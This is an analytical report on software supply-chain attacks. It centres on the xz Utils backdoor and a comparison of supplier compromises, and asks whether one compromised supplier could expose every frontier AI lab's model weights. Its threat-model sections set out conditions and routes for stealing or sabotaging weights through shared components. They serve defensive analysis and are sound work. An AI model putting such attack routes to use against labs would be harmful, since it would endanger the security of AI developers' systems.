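| Red Hat | Fedora 40 beta and Rawhide, Fedora's development version | Red Hat Enterprise Linux |
| SUSE | openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS, 7–28 March | SUSE Linux Enterprise and openSUSE Leap |
| Ubuntu | Optional proposed updates for the unreleased 24.04 | Older releases and daily test images of 24.04 |
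| Kali Linux | Updates from 26 to 29 March | Not applicable |

The details come from the distributions' notices and, for Kali, from AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)*. An affected version number did not always mean a working backdoor. Red Hat (2024) believed the malicious code had not taken effect in its Fedora 40 builds. Amazon Linux, which matters to AWS customers, was unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Latest Ubuntu beta and other Linux distros delayed by xz-utils security issues*.

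Most production servers run stable releases, so few of them would have had the backdoor in March 2024. The stable release closest to including it was probably Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term support release of the kind companies often choose for servers. It was due on 25 April, less than four weeks after Freund's warning. OMG! Ubuntu reported that the malicious versions had reached only the proposed updates, so they might still have missed the final release. Had the backdoor gone unnoticed for another month, though, the attacker could have got into servers that would keep the same release for years.

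Responding to the backdoor took a lot of work, even though it had no known victims. Canonical announced in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) that it would rebuild every package it had built for Ubuntu 24.04 since 26 February, which delayed the beta by a week. Debian stopped its package builds to reinstall the build machines. Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, advised Tumbleweed users to reinstall any machine whose SSH service was open to the internet, because they probably could not tell whether an attacker had used the backdoor.

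### Was it a state?

Akamai's researchers noted that such long operations are usually the work of state-backed attackers, but did not know which state might be responsible. The attacker worked for 29 months without any visible income and kept several identities going. The private key also fits an intelligence service, which would want to choose its targets and keep others out. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, thought the operation matched the pattern of APT29, a group that analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

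The attack's likely cost is weaker evidence than the attacker's patience, because some criminals could have afforded it but most would not wait 29 months to be paid. Two full-time engineers at $200,000 a year each would have cost just under $1 million over that time. That is within the budget RAND gives for an OC3 operation, the level of a cybercrime syndicate, although RAND expects such an operation to last months. A company that sells access to computers could have afforded it too, and would also have wanted a backdoor that nobody else could use.

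The quality of the work is mixed evidence on whether a state team built the backdoor. The code was complex and well hidden, but it slowed logins and set off errors in a common testing tool. A state team with plenty of time might have tested it better, though the coming change to systemd might have made such a team rush.

Investigators have tried to work out Jia Tan's location from the time stamps on Jia Tan's work. Most are in UTC+8, a time zone that includes China. A contributor to the Openwall mailing list thought some exceptions might be revealing, but then traced them to an innocent cause and called them "a red herring". Even a consistent pattern proves little about location, because anyone can change a computer's time zone.

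No government has publicly attributed the attack. In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) writes that nobody has identified the attacker and that nobody may ever do so. Schneier adds that no one has seen the code the attacker planned to run through the backdoor, so its purpose is unknown. Based on the public evidence, a state was most likely responsible, but the evidence isn't strong enough to name one.

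A state can also gain access to a project without spending years as a contributor. In 2026, a North Korean group did so by taking over an Axios maintainer's account.

### Did open source catch it, or did luck?

Freund could trace a slow login through several programs because he could read and rebuild all of them. After he published his findings, other developers analysed the backdoor together and distributions removed it within days. A customer who noticed the same delay in closed software could have reported it to the supplier, but would have found it much harder to prove that someone had planted malicious code.

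Before then, however, nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code, even though the repository was public throughout the attack. Packagers at several distributions accepted the new versions. Dirk Mueller, who had put the backdoored version into Tumbleweed, recounts in *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor* that he learned of the problem only when SUSE's security team received a hint a few days before the public warning (Mueller, 2024). Malware scanners would not have helped much either, since Red Hat searched for the malicious component in VirusTotal, a large shared database of suspicious files, and found no match.

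The discovery depended partly on luck, because Freund happened to be measuring performance on an affected machine and might not have noticed a faster backdoor. But he had the chance to find it because distributions publish test versions, partly so that people will find faults before a stable release. The case shows that open source makes a suspicious symptom easier to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence that volunteers will find a backdoor that causes no symptoms.

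Ordinary flaws can also go unnoticed for years in public code. Collin reviewed xz after the attack and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. In 2026, heise's *XZ Utils 5.8.3* reported a vulnerability that had been present since version 5.0.0 and had gone unnoticed both before the attack and during the scrutiny that followed.

Nobody knows how many similar attempts have succeeded. In April 2024, two open-source foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned that xz might not be an isolated case, after strangers had used similar pressure to seek control of JavaScript projects.

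### Research and reforms since 2024

Recent studies focus more on how the attacker gained authority. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) identifies several methods, including contributing steadily, taking part in code reviews, arguing for more maintainers, and moving the project to GitHub, where the attacker could gain control of it. *Closing the Chain* (2025) uses MITRE's standard catalogue of attack techniques to compare xz with the SolarWinds attack and the Log4j flaw. The catalogue had no technique that described the pressure on Collin, so the researchers added one, which suggests that defenders had not been planning for it.

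*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) treats such social changes as possible warning signs alongside changes in the code. A system could flag a project where a newcomer gains release rights, takes over security reports and weakens a test. The first two also happen when a tired maintainer finds a genuine successor. A tool that flagged every handover would produce many false alarms and might discourage the help that small projects need.

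*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes a collection of approved components. Several people would review each component and run it in an isolated environment before certification, and public logs would record every signature. Requiring several reviewers would have made Jia Tan's work harder if they had examined the release archive as well as the repository. The other measures might have helped less. Jia Tan's signature was genuine, so a log would simply have recorded it, and isolated testing might have missed the backdoor because it stayed inactive when it detected some debugging tools.

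Reproducible builds have a similar limit. They let different people compile the same source into identical files, so a secretly altered package stands out. But the xz source archive was already malicious, so rebuilding from it would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the public repository was the useful check. Arch Linux switched the source of its xz package to the repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Jia Tan had offered a fix for an apparent reproducibility problem in November 2021, so the attacker evidently did not see reproducible builds as an obstacle.

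Funding has changed less for small projects. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* argues that companies that profit from volunteers' code should help to secure it, and expresses hope that liability rules will push them to do so. Mastronardi found that large companies pay many of the engineers who write the Linux kernel, while small components still go without support. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, though Finnish fundraising law bars him from accepting money from people in Finland. Donations may let a maintainer spend more time on a project, but they do not provide a second person to check releases.

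Old copies of the backdoor also remain available. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found it in at least 35 container images on Docker Hub, some maintained by Debian. Debian kept its images online as historical records and said nobody should use them on real systems. Containers don't usually run sshd, so the immediate danger is small, but a team that builds on an old image could reintroduce the backdoored library.

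### What a similar backdoor could do in a GPU cluster

Red Hat's investigators concluded that the xz backdoor essentially needed a standard Linux server. A GPU server with an x86 processor and an affected distribution would have qualified. The backdoor would not have worked on newer NVIDIA systems that pair GPUs with Arm processors, but an attacker could have prepared a version for them.

The attacker would still have needed a network connection to sshd. A careful lab does not expose its training machines to the internet, so the attacker would first have had to compromise something inside the lab's network, such as a researcher's laptop or the gateway through which staff log in. The backdoor would then have given the attacker administrator rights on every affected machine within reach, and file permissions would no longer have protected the weights. Because the command ran before the login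 finished, the intrusion might not have appeared in the usual records of successful logins.

The xz backdoor waited for commands and did not contact an outside server, so a lab that watched only for unusual outgoing traffic would probably have missed it until the attacker tried to send data out. Isolating the cluster from other networks would have protected it better, though not against a malicious library with built-in instructions. Python's standard library includes a module that loads liblzma, so malicious code in liblzma could run inside a training program and change the model without using sshd.

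Waiting a week before installing new releases would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM, but not xz 5.6.0, because the wait would have ended on 2 March, 27 days before the public warning. Labs that used only stable distributions were safe in March 2024 because those distributions wait much longer to adopt new releases.

A lab can use a version of sshd that doesn't load liblzma and allow SSH connections only from a few closely monitored machines. Removing one library would not end the risk. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that this attacker would have chosen another route if sshd had not loaded liblzma. A lab therefore needs to know every library that its privileged programs load, including those written by unpaid volunteers who don't appear on a list of its suppliers.

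## Could one compromised supplier reach every frontier lab at once?

No publicly known supplier compromise has reached a frontier lab's training cluster. Some compromises have affected several AI companies at once, but mainly through developers' machines, build services and contractors.

Two attacks in late 2026 followed this pattern. On 17 November, an attacker published malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI quarantined the first. In October, an attacker placed an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on a marketplace run by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code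 Extension* traces that attack to a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Fireworks had exposed the key.

### The cases compared

"None known" in the table means there is no public evidence.

| Supplier | Kind of event | Time undetected | Exposed | Known harm | Access gained | Training cluster reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov, 2021 | Altered script | 60 days | Number not published | A few customers, including Rapid7 and HashiCorp | Secrets in customers' builds | None known |
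| NVIDIA, 2022 | Theft of files and keys | Not established | Not established | NVIDIA | Staff credentials, two expired signing certificates | None known |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Theft of stored secrets | 13 days | Every customer with stored secrets | Fewer than five customers reported misuse | Customers' keys and tokens | None known |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Stolen signing key | Access lasted at least six weeks | Nearly all Exchange Online accounts | 22 organisations | Any user's mailbox | None known |
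| PyTorch, 2023 | Researchers' demonstration | Not established | PyTorch's users | None known | Repository control, upload keys | Not attempted |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Planted backdoor | 34 days | Users of several Linux test versions | None known | Administrator rights | None known |
| NVIDIA container toolkit, 2024–25 | Accidental flaws | Not established | About a third of cloud environments, by Wiz's estimates | None known | Control of the host machine | None known |
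| tj-actions, 2025 | Moved version tags | Hours, but 98 days from the first theft | Over 23,000 repositories | 218 repositories leaked secrets | Secrets in builds | None known |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious releases | About 40 minutes for LiteLLM | About 2,500 organisations, potentially | Mercor; police estimate over 1,000 victims of the wider campaign | Credentials, possibly whole Kubernetes clusters | None known |
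| Axios, March 2026 | Malicious releases | A few hours | Number not established | Signs of compromise on 135 machines | Permissions of each affected job or machine | None known |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Malicious releases | Not established | Number not established | OpenAI and Mistral | Credentials on devices and in repositories | No sign, by both companies' accounts |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Malicious release | About two hours | About 49,000 downloads | No victim confirmed by 26 October | Cloud and developer credentials | None known |
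| Cursor, October 2026 | Altered extension | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Cursor | Attempted backdoor on developers' machines | None known |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Malicious releases | Not established | 192,534 downloads a month | Not established | Credentials, possibly new cloud tokens | None known |
| Exchange Online, November 2026 | Outage | Obvious at once | Customers worldwide | Loss of service for almost 24 hours | None | No |

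Malicious packages now tend to stay on public registries only briefly. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that researchers detected an altered package from the cloud company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after its publication. The Codecov, Microsoft and xz attacks lasted weeks, and a customer or an outside engineer discovered each of them.

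### Four conditions for reaching every lab

To steal every frontier lab's weights through one component, an attacker would need all of the following:

1. Every lab uses the component.
2. Each lab accepts the bad version before anyone finds it.
3. The component runs where the weights are, or holds keys that lead there.
4. The attacker can act, or remove data, without being noticed.

The labs do not have to install the bad version on the same day. If lab *i* waits dᵢ days after release before installing it, the malicious code must remain undetected for T days, where:

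T > max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Suppose five labs install a new version after 2, 10, 30, 60 and 120 days. Malicious code that stayed hidden for 34 days, like the xz backdoor, would reach three of them. It would have to stay hidden for four months to reach all five. The delay is close to zero when every build downloads the software again, as many Codecov customers' builds did with its script.

### How reach shrank at tj-actions

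The tj-actions attack shows how exposure can shrink with each successive condition. The figures below are Endor Labs' counts, as reported by Daily Security Review.

| What happened | Repositories | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action during the attack | 5,416, from 4,072 organisations | Not applicable |
| Ran it during that time | 614 | 11% |
| Leaked secrets in their logs | 218 | 36% |

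Only 4% of the repositories that referred to the action leaked secrets. Most of the others never ran the malicious code, and some ran it but had no secrets to leak.

Most of the leaked secrets were short-lived, so probably far fewer than 218 repositories gave the attacker lasting access. None of these counts shows how many repositories led to another system.

A frontier lab's risk could be quite different from 4%. Large labs build software constantly, so they would be more likely than a hobby project to run a compromised action over a weekend, but they may also pin their dependencies more carefully. An attacker interested in one lab can prepare for its builds, as the tj-actions attacker did for Coinbase.

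### Which layers could meet the conditions

NVIDIA's driver and firmware have the access an attacker would need to steal model weights, but Google doesn't use them to train Gemini, and Anthropic uses them for only part of its work. OpenAI, Meta and xAI are more exposed. Even so, a malicious driver would have to stay hidden until each of them installed it, and the attacker would have to send the stolen weights out over a network that the lab can monitor separately.

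TSMC makes chips for all of these companies, but the designs differ. An attacker at the factory would need to alter each design separately, long before the chips reached a cluster.

Linux comes closer to meeting the conditions because its privileged kernel generally runs on the host machines whichever accelerator a lab chooses. The main obstacle is getting every lab to accept the compromised code, since labs can use different distributions and kernel versions or build their own. The xz backdoor, for example, worked only on some distributions. Malicious code that entered the common kernel source and stayed hidden for a year or more might overcome that obstacle. Of the dependencies considered here, Linux seems the most plausible route to every lab's cluster, though still an unlikely one.

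No cloud provider is known to host every lab's training. Google has the widest known connections. It owns Google DeepMind and has cloud contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and, reportedly, Meta. Public evidence doesn't show whether one intrusion could reach all four labs, or whether Meta keeps frontier weights in Google's cloud.

Customers cannot pin a provider's control plane to one version or delay its updates, so a lab's own rules for accepting software would not help if an attacker altered the control plane. Theft would still be harder if the lab alone held its keys and the provider could not change the limits on outgoing data.

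Cen and colleagues found 1,019 organisations within two reported links downstream of Google, 1,018 for Amazon and 1,017 for NVIDIA, counting only links that represent the supply of goods and services. These figures indicate only potential reach, because a reported link doesn't show that an intruder could use it to get from one organisation to another.

No single framework is known to reach every frontier lab. Google trains with JAX instead of PyTorch, and labs that share a framework may run different versions. JAX and PyTorch both depend on Python and some of the same libraries, so an attacker might reach more labs through a small shared library than through either framework.

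Developer tools such as public registries and code-hosting services may be the most widely shared layer, although no lab has published a full list of what it uses. The TanStack attack, which reached both OpenAI and Mistral, involved 84 malicious packages (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*).

These tools rarely run where the weights are stored, so the attacker would need to find keys that give access to them. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes how the altered Trivy action searched the build process's memory on GitHub's machines, but searched files much more broadly on customers' own machines. A lab that runs its own build machines, perhaps because its tests need GPUs, could therefore lose keys unrelated to the build job.

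### The case for simultaneous reach

The layers are less separate than they look in a list. A lab may also use a component without knowing it. According to SecurityWeek, over 3,000 other actions directly used the reviewdog action that the tj-actions attacker altered.

Attackers can use stolen credentials to reach systems beyond the component they first compromised. Network Security Magazine reports that the breach at Fireworks exposed Cursor's key and has been linked to data thefts at Uber and Notion. The malware in Microsoft's Agent Framework collected stored passwords and also tried to obtain new cloud tokens. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that replacing stored passwords is not enough in such cases, because a build system that can request new tokens is itself a credential.

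Automatic updates shorten the time defenders have to respond. In October, the malicious version of LiteLLM was also in its Docker images, including the one tagged "latest". The images stayed online for 57 minutes after the PyPI version was gone, based on times in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A cluster that fetched the latest image whenever a job started could have installed the malware without anyone deciding to update.

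A simulation of banks illustrates how compromises might spread between suppliers. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, modelled 60 AI vendors serving 220 banks. When *k* compromised vendors each share a bank with another vendor, that vendor's chance of infection in one step is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

Here α is the chance of infection from each compromised vendor. If α were 5%, ten compromised vendors would create a 40% chance of infection. In the simulation, attacks that began at the most critical vendors caused average losses about 8.3 times as high as attacks that began at mid-ranked vendors, although the most critical vendors' criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high.

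The result depends on the assumption that sharing a customer is enough for an infection to spread, but real attackers need a usable credential or another connection. Leytes used synthetic data and warns against reading the numbers as forecasts, so the model can help readers think about chains of compromise but isn't evidence about frontier labs.

### The case against it

Google's separate chips and framework make it the lab least exposed to NVIDIA and PyTorch, which is an obstacle to reaching every lab through one supplier. An attacker could target different components at different labs, but would then need to keep several compromises hidden at the same time.

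Stolen credentials also have to work at each lab. An automated worm can collect keys from five companies in an hour, but each company will have different permissions, networks and storage names. Somebody would probably have to explore each one, and every extra login gives defenders another chance to notice. Martin reported that the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October tried stolen AWS credentials within hours. Trying a key, however, is much easier than finding and copying terabytes of weights.

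Separating office systems from clusters also appears to have helped, since OpenAI found no evidence that the TanStack malware spread from employees' devices to production systems. But this doesn't show that separation would stop malicious code that staff approved and moved into the cluster themselves.

One compromised supplier could plausibly expose several labs' office systems, developers' machines and research secrets in the same week. An attacker seems unlikely to steal every lab's model weights this way, mainly because they would have to stay hidden in several differently built clusters.

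### Disruption needs less than theft

An attacker who only wants to stop work may not need to hide once the damage begins. Every lab still has to use the component and install the bad version, and the code needs permission to stop jobs or delete files. Updating at different times protects the labs less if the code does nothing until all of them have installed it.

Some malware already combines theft with destruction. Mishcon de Reya reports that the worm in the Tensorlake package could, under certain conditions, erase a victim's home directory if the victim cancelled a stolen GitHub token. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that TeamPCP has publicly said it wants to work with ransomware groups. A lab with protected copies of its checkpoints could recover from such an attack, but might lose days or weeks of training.

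Quiet sabotage is harder than disruption because the changes must go unnoticed, perhaps until the lab releases the model. Unlike theft, though, it doesn't require data to leave the cluster.

An attacker can steal research secrets without access to a cluster. For example, The Next Web (2026) reports that the breach at Mercor may have exposed how AI companies select and label data and plan their training.

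### What undetected cases could change

Twelve of the fifteen cases in the table involved malicious intruders, and none is known to have reached a frontier lab's training cluster. That is weak evidence that supplier intrusions rarely reach one. If one in ten did, and these twelve were a random sample, there would still be a 28% chance of finding none (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

The table is also less likely to include careful attacks. People discovered several of the listed attacks because the malware slowed a computer, contacted an unusual address or left a file that failed a check. The detection times in the table are therefore probably shorter than the average for all attacks. Attackers can also remove evidence. In October, LiteLLM's attacker used one engineer's account to delete workflow records, which limited what investigators could examine, according to Help Net Security.

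Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab might not notice the theft, and might not announce it if it did. Judging by the public record, frequent, careless theft of weights through shared suppliers is unlikely, because some attempts would probably have come to light. The record is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a state compromised one component years ago and has used it sparingly.

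## One shared supplier or several: what diversity does for security

The labs use different chips, clouds and software, which makes it hard for an attacker to reach all of them through one supplier. It is less clear that each lab should use as many suppliers as it can. Security researchers have argued over a similar idea for more than twenty years, and some of its early supporters later had doubts.

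### The argument against monoculture

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The term comes from biology, where a single disease can wipe out a field planted with one crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance of personal computers had created the same danger. It cited a figure that put Windows at 94% of US consumer client software sales in 2002.

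Their argument depends on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A spare machine protects against random faults because it seldom breaks at the same time as the original, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw in both. Geer and colleagues thought the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread so fast because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, added that common products also attract more attackers, and called the combined effect the "monoculture penalty".

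Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or critical industry. This limit would be more likely to slow a worm than to stop it. Suppose each infected machine attacks ten others, and every Windows machine is vulnerable. If Windows has a 94% share, those ten attempts produce 9.4 new infections on average. With a 50% share, they produce five, so the worm still spreads. The main benefit of the limit would be that half the machines kept working.

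The report's publisher, a computer industry association, had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, though it said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently. Their argument applies better to some of a lab's systems than to others. They worried most about ordinary users' computers, and thought society could protect a few unique, valuable machines by concentrating skilled people around them. A training cluster is one of those valuable machines, but developers' laptops and build services are more like ordinary users' computers, and worms have already spread through these laptops and services.

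### Attacks that variety helps or hinders

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven people who wrote the 2003 report, later described several flaws in its argument. His essay *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He also thought that two products add little variety compared with the hundreds of varieties that give a crop its resistance to disease. Geer came to treat whether identical computers help or harm security as unsettled, calling it a "head-scratching question" in a later essay for ACM Queue.

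The most useful analysis came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not the Schneier above), computer scientists at Cornell University. Their paper *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) argues that a monoculture could be a sensible defence if software automatically varied each copy. They had organised a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to run almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three kinds.

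| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of using varied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how administrators or users set up a machine | Harmful, because somebody will probably set up at least one machine badly |
| Technology | Errors in the software's design or code | Helpful, because one error affects fewer machines |
| Trust | Machines that trust one another too much | Harmful, because the attacker can enter through the weakest machine and move on |

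Most of the known harm to AI companies came from configuration mistakes and misplaced trust. For example, OpenAI's signing workflow ran a malicious version of Axios partly because of its own settings. NVIDIA's container toolkit had serious flaws in the software itself, but no publicly known victims. On this evidence, diversity would have prevented less harm than the monoculture argument suggests. But Birman and Schneider warned that a state is unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so past attacks are a poor guide to how a state would attack a better-defended target.

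Their preferred defence was artificial diversity, in which every copy of a program does the same job but differs internally. Windows Vista, for instance, varied where the operating system's code and data sat in memory. An attack that relied on a fixed location would usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. This protects secrets, but the crashes interrupt service and the protection sometimes fails. It would do little against a malicious release, because the attacker's code arrives as part of the program and the system rearranges it along with everything else.

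### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Products from separate suppliers may still have the same flaws. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't make another more likely to fail on it.

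*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before facing a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

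The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. To find how often two or more should fail together, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate, pᵢ:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that no program fails on a test, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number of joint failures in a million tests as 127, but the actual number was 1,255. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

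People who work separately can still fail on the same problems because some problems are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0001% of them, but both actually fail on about 0.01%, 100 times as many. In the experiment, four of the 27 programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways.

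Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result came from one small problem and might not hold for others. Most of the students also had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming objected that teams following best practice could achieve independence.

Two studies in 2026 repeated the test with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 working programs in three languages. They found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, computing the wrong circle around three points, appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, though none of the programs written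 by OpenAI's Codex failed.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made but left many that programs shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The gain was smaller still when all the programs came from the same model. A lab that had an AI model write its own replacement for a shared library might therefore reproduce some of the library's errors.

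These experiments on accidental errors suggest that two suppliers' container tools or drivers could have similar flaws. A backdoor planted at one supplier, however, will not appear at another by coincidence. It could reach both if they use the same component or if one attacker breaks into both.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders, which runs partly in the Windows kernel. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

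The outage is a rough natural experiment, because similar organisations were running different software when it happened. Windows machines without Falcon kept working, as did Mac and Linux machines with Falcon, because the faulty file was only for Windows. A company with a mix of machines could keep part of its business going. The comparison is imperfect, because organisations choose their own security software, and those that bought Falcon may have had more to lose from an outage.

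The crashed machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, so a 50% cap on any one product's market share would not have prevented the disruption. Falcon's market share mattered less than its kernel privileges, the importance of its customers, and CrowdStrike's ability to update all of them at almost the same time. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* notes that the case differs from the usual monoculture story, which starts with an overlooked vulnerability. It reports that six weeks before the outage, CrowdStrike vice president Drew Bagley warned against systems that "risk crumbling from a single point of failure".

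The outage is evidence about continuity, not secrecy, because nobody gained access to the affected machines. A company that had put Falcon on half its machines and a competing product on the rest would have kept half of them running. It would also have given two suppliers privileged access, and if both halves held the same secrets, an attacker could have stolen those secrets through either product.

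### Five labs with one supplier or five

To see how the number of suppliers changes the risk, suppose each of five labs keeps its model weights with one supplier, and every supplier has a 2% chance each year of a compromise that exposes its customers' weights. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. All the suppliers are equally secure, unlike in the earlier cloud example, where the shared provider was more secure than the labs' own systems.

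If all five labs use the same supplier, they are safe or exposed together. If each uses a different supplier, and the compromises are independent, then:

P(all five exposed) = 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000000003

P(at least one exposed) = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

| | One shared supplier | Five independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs exposed | 2% | About 3 in a billion |
| At least one lab exposed | 2% | 9.6% |
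| Expected number of labs exposed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Using several suppliers almost eliminates the chance of losing every lab's work at once, but it doesn't reduce the average number of labs exposed. It spreads the same expected harm over more years, with fewer labs affected each time. That is a clear improvement for a government that fears losing all the work at once.

Using several suppliers makes it harder to keep frontier models away from a particular attacker. A thief who needs only one frontier model gains little from stealing four more of similar ability, and the chance that at least one lab is exposed is almost five times as high with five suppliers as with one shared supplier.

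The 9.6% figure holds only if attackers try all five suppliers as hard as they would have tried one. An attacker who can make only one attempt has the same 2% chance with one supplier or five if the suppliers are equally secure, but in practice they won't be. If the five suppliers' chances of compromise were 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%, the average would still be 2%, but an attacker who knew this would choose the 4% supplier and double the chance of success. But a single shared supplier would probably attract more attempts, which could raise its chance of compromise above 2%.

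### One lab with two suppliers

The same trade-off exists within a lab. Anthropic already uses several chip families. Suppose a lab keeps a readable copy of its weights with each of two suppliers. Each supplier has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, and a compromise lets an attacker both steal the weights there and shut down the service. The attacker can steal the weights through either supplier, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Stopping the lab's work completely requires shutting down both suppliers, which has a chance of 0.02², or 0.04%.

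Supplier diversity therefore helps keep services running, because one working supplier is enough, but it makes secrets harder to protect, because an attacker can steal them by compromising any one supplier. Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture*, another version of the 2010 essay, argues that a varied network is less secure because a network's security depends mainly on its weakest component, but this reasoning fits theft well and outages poorly.

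A lab can change the trade-off by deciding what each supplier holds.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of losing access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copy with one supplier | 2% | 2% |
| Readable copy with each of two | 4% | 0.04% |
| Encrypted weights with one, the only key with the other | 0.04% | 4% |
| Readable copy with one, encrypted backup with the other, key held by the lab | 2% | 0.04% |

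The third arrangement reverses the second, because a thief would need access to both suppliers, and so would the lab. The last keeps most of the benefit of a second supplier without adding to the risk of theft, provided that the lab keeps its key secret and doesn't lose it. But if the first supplier failed, the lab would have to stop work until it had restored the backup somewhere else. Encryption also protects only stored weights, not weights in use.

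Using several suppliers can make sabotage harder. If a lab ran the same calculation on three suppliers' systems and accepted the majority result, an attacker would have to corrupt at least two of them. If each had a 2% chance of being corrupted, the chance of this happening would be about 0.12%. But all three systems would need the weights, so the chance of theft would rise from 2% to 5.9%. Few labs could afford to train a model three times. A lab could instead repeat a small sample of steps on different chips and compare the results, but different chips round numbers differently, so small discrepancies would not necessarily mean sabotage.

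Comparing two systems can reveal an error without showing which system is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This response works when stopping is safe. A lab can usually pause a training run to investigate, so even two systems could be useful for detecting sabotage.

### When separate suppliers share something

The chance of all five suppliers being compromised is tiny if the compromises are independent. But several apparently separate systems can fail through something they share, which engineers call common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

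Suppose that 10% of compromises strike a layer that all five suppliers share, such as the Linux kernel. Each supplier still has a total risk of about 2%, but a tenth of it now comes from an event that affects everyone:

P(all five exposed) ≥ 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002

The chance that every lab is exposed at once is now at least 0.2%, more than 600,000 times the figure for independent suppliers. That is still a tenth of the 2% risk with one shared supplier, so using several suppliers remains worthwhile as protection against the worst case. The chance that at least one lab is exposed falls only slightly, from 9.6% to 8.9%.

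The 10% is also an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If only 1% of compromises affected the shared layer, the chance of losing all five suppliers would be about 0.02%, and nearly all of that would still come from the shared layer. Adding a sixth or seventh supplier would make almost no difference, so labs worried about a simultaneous compromise would gain more by securing the components that all their suppliers use.

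The lab with two suppliers is also less protected than it first appeared. If 10% of compromises affect both suppliers, the chance of losing both services is about 0.23% instead of 0.04%. Adding the second supplier then reduces the chance of a complete loss by a factor of about nine rather than fifty.

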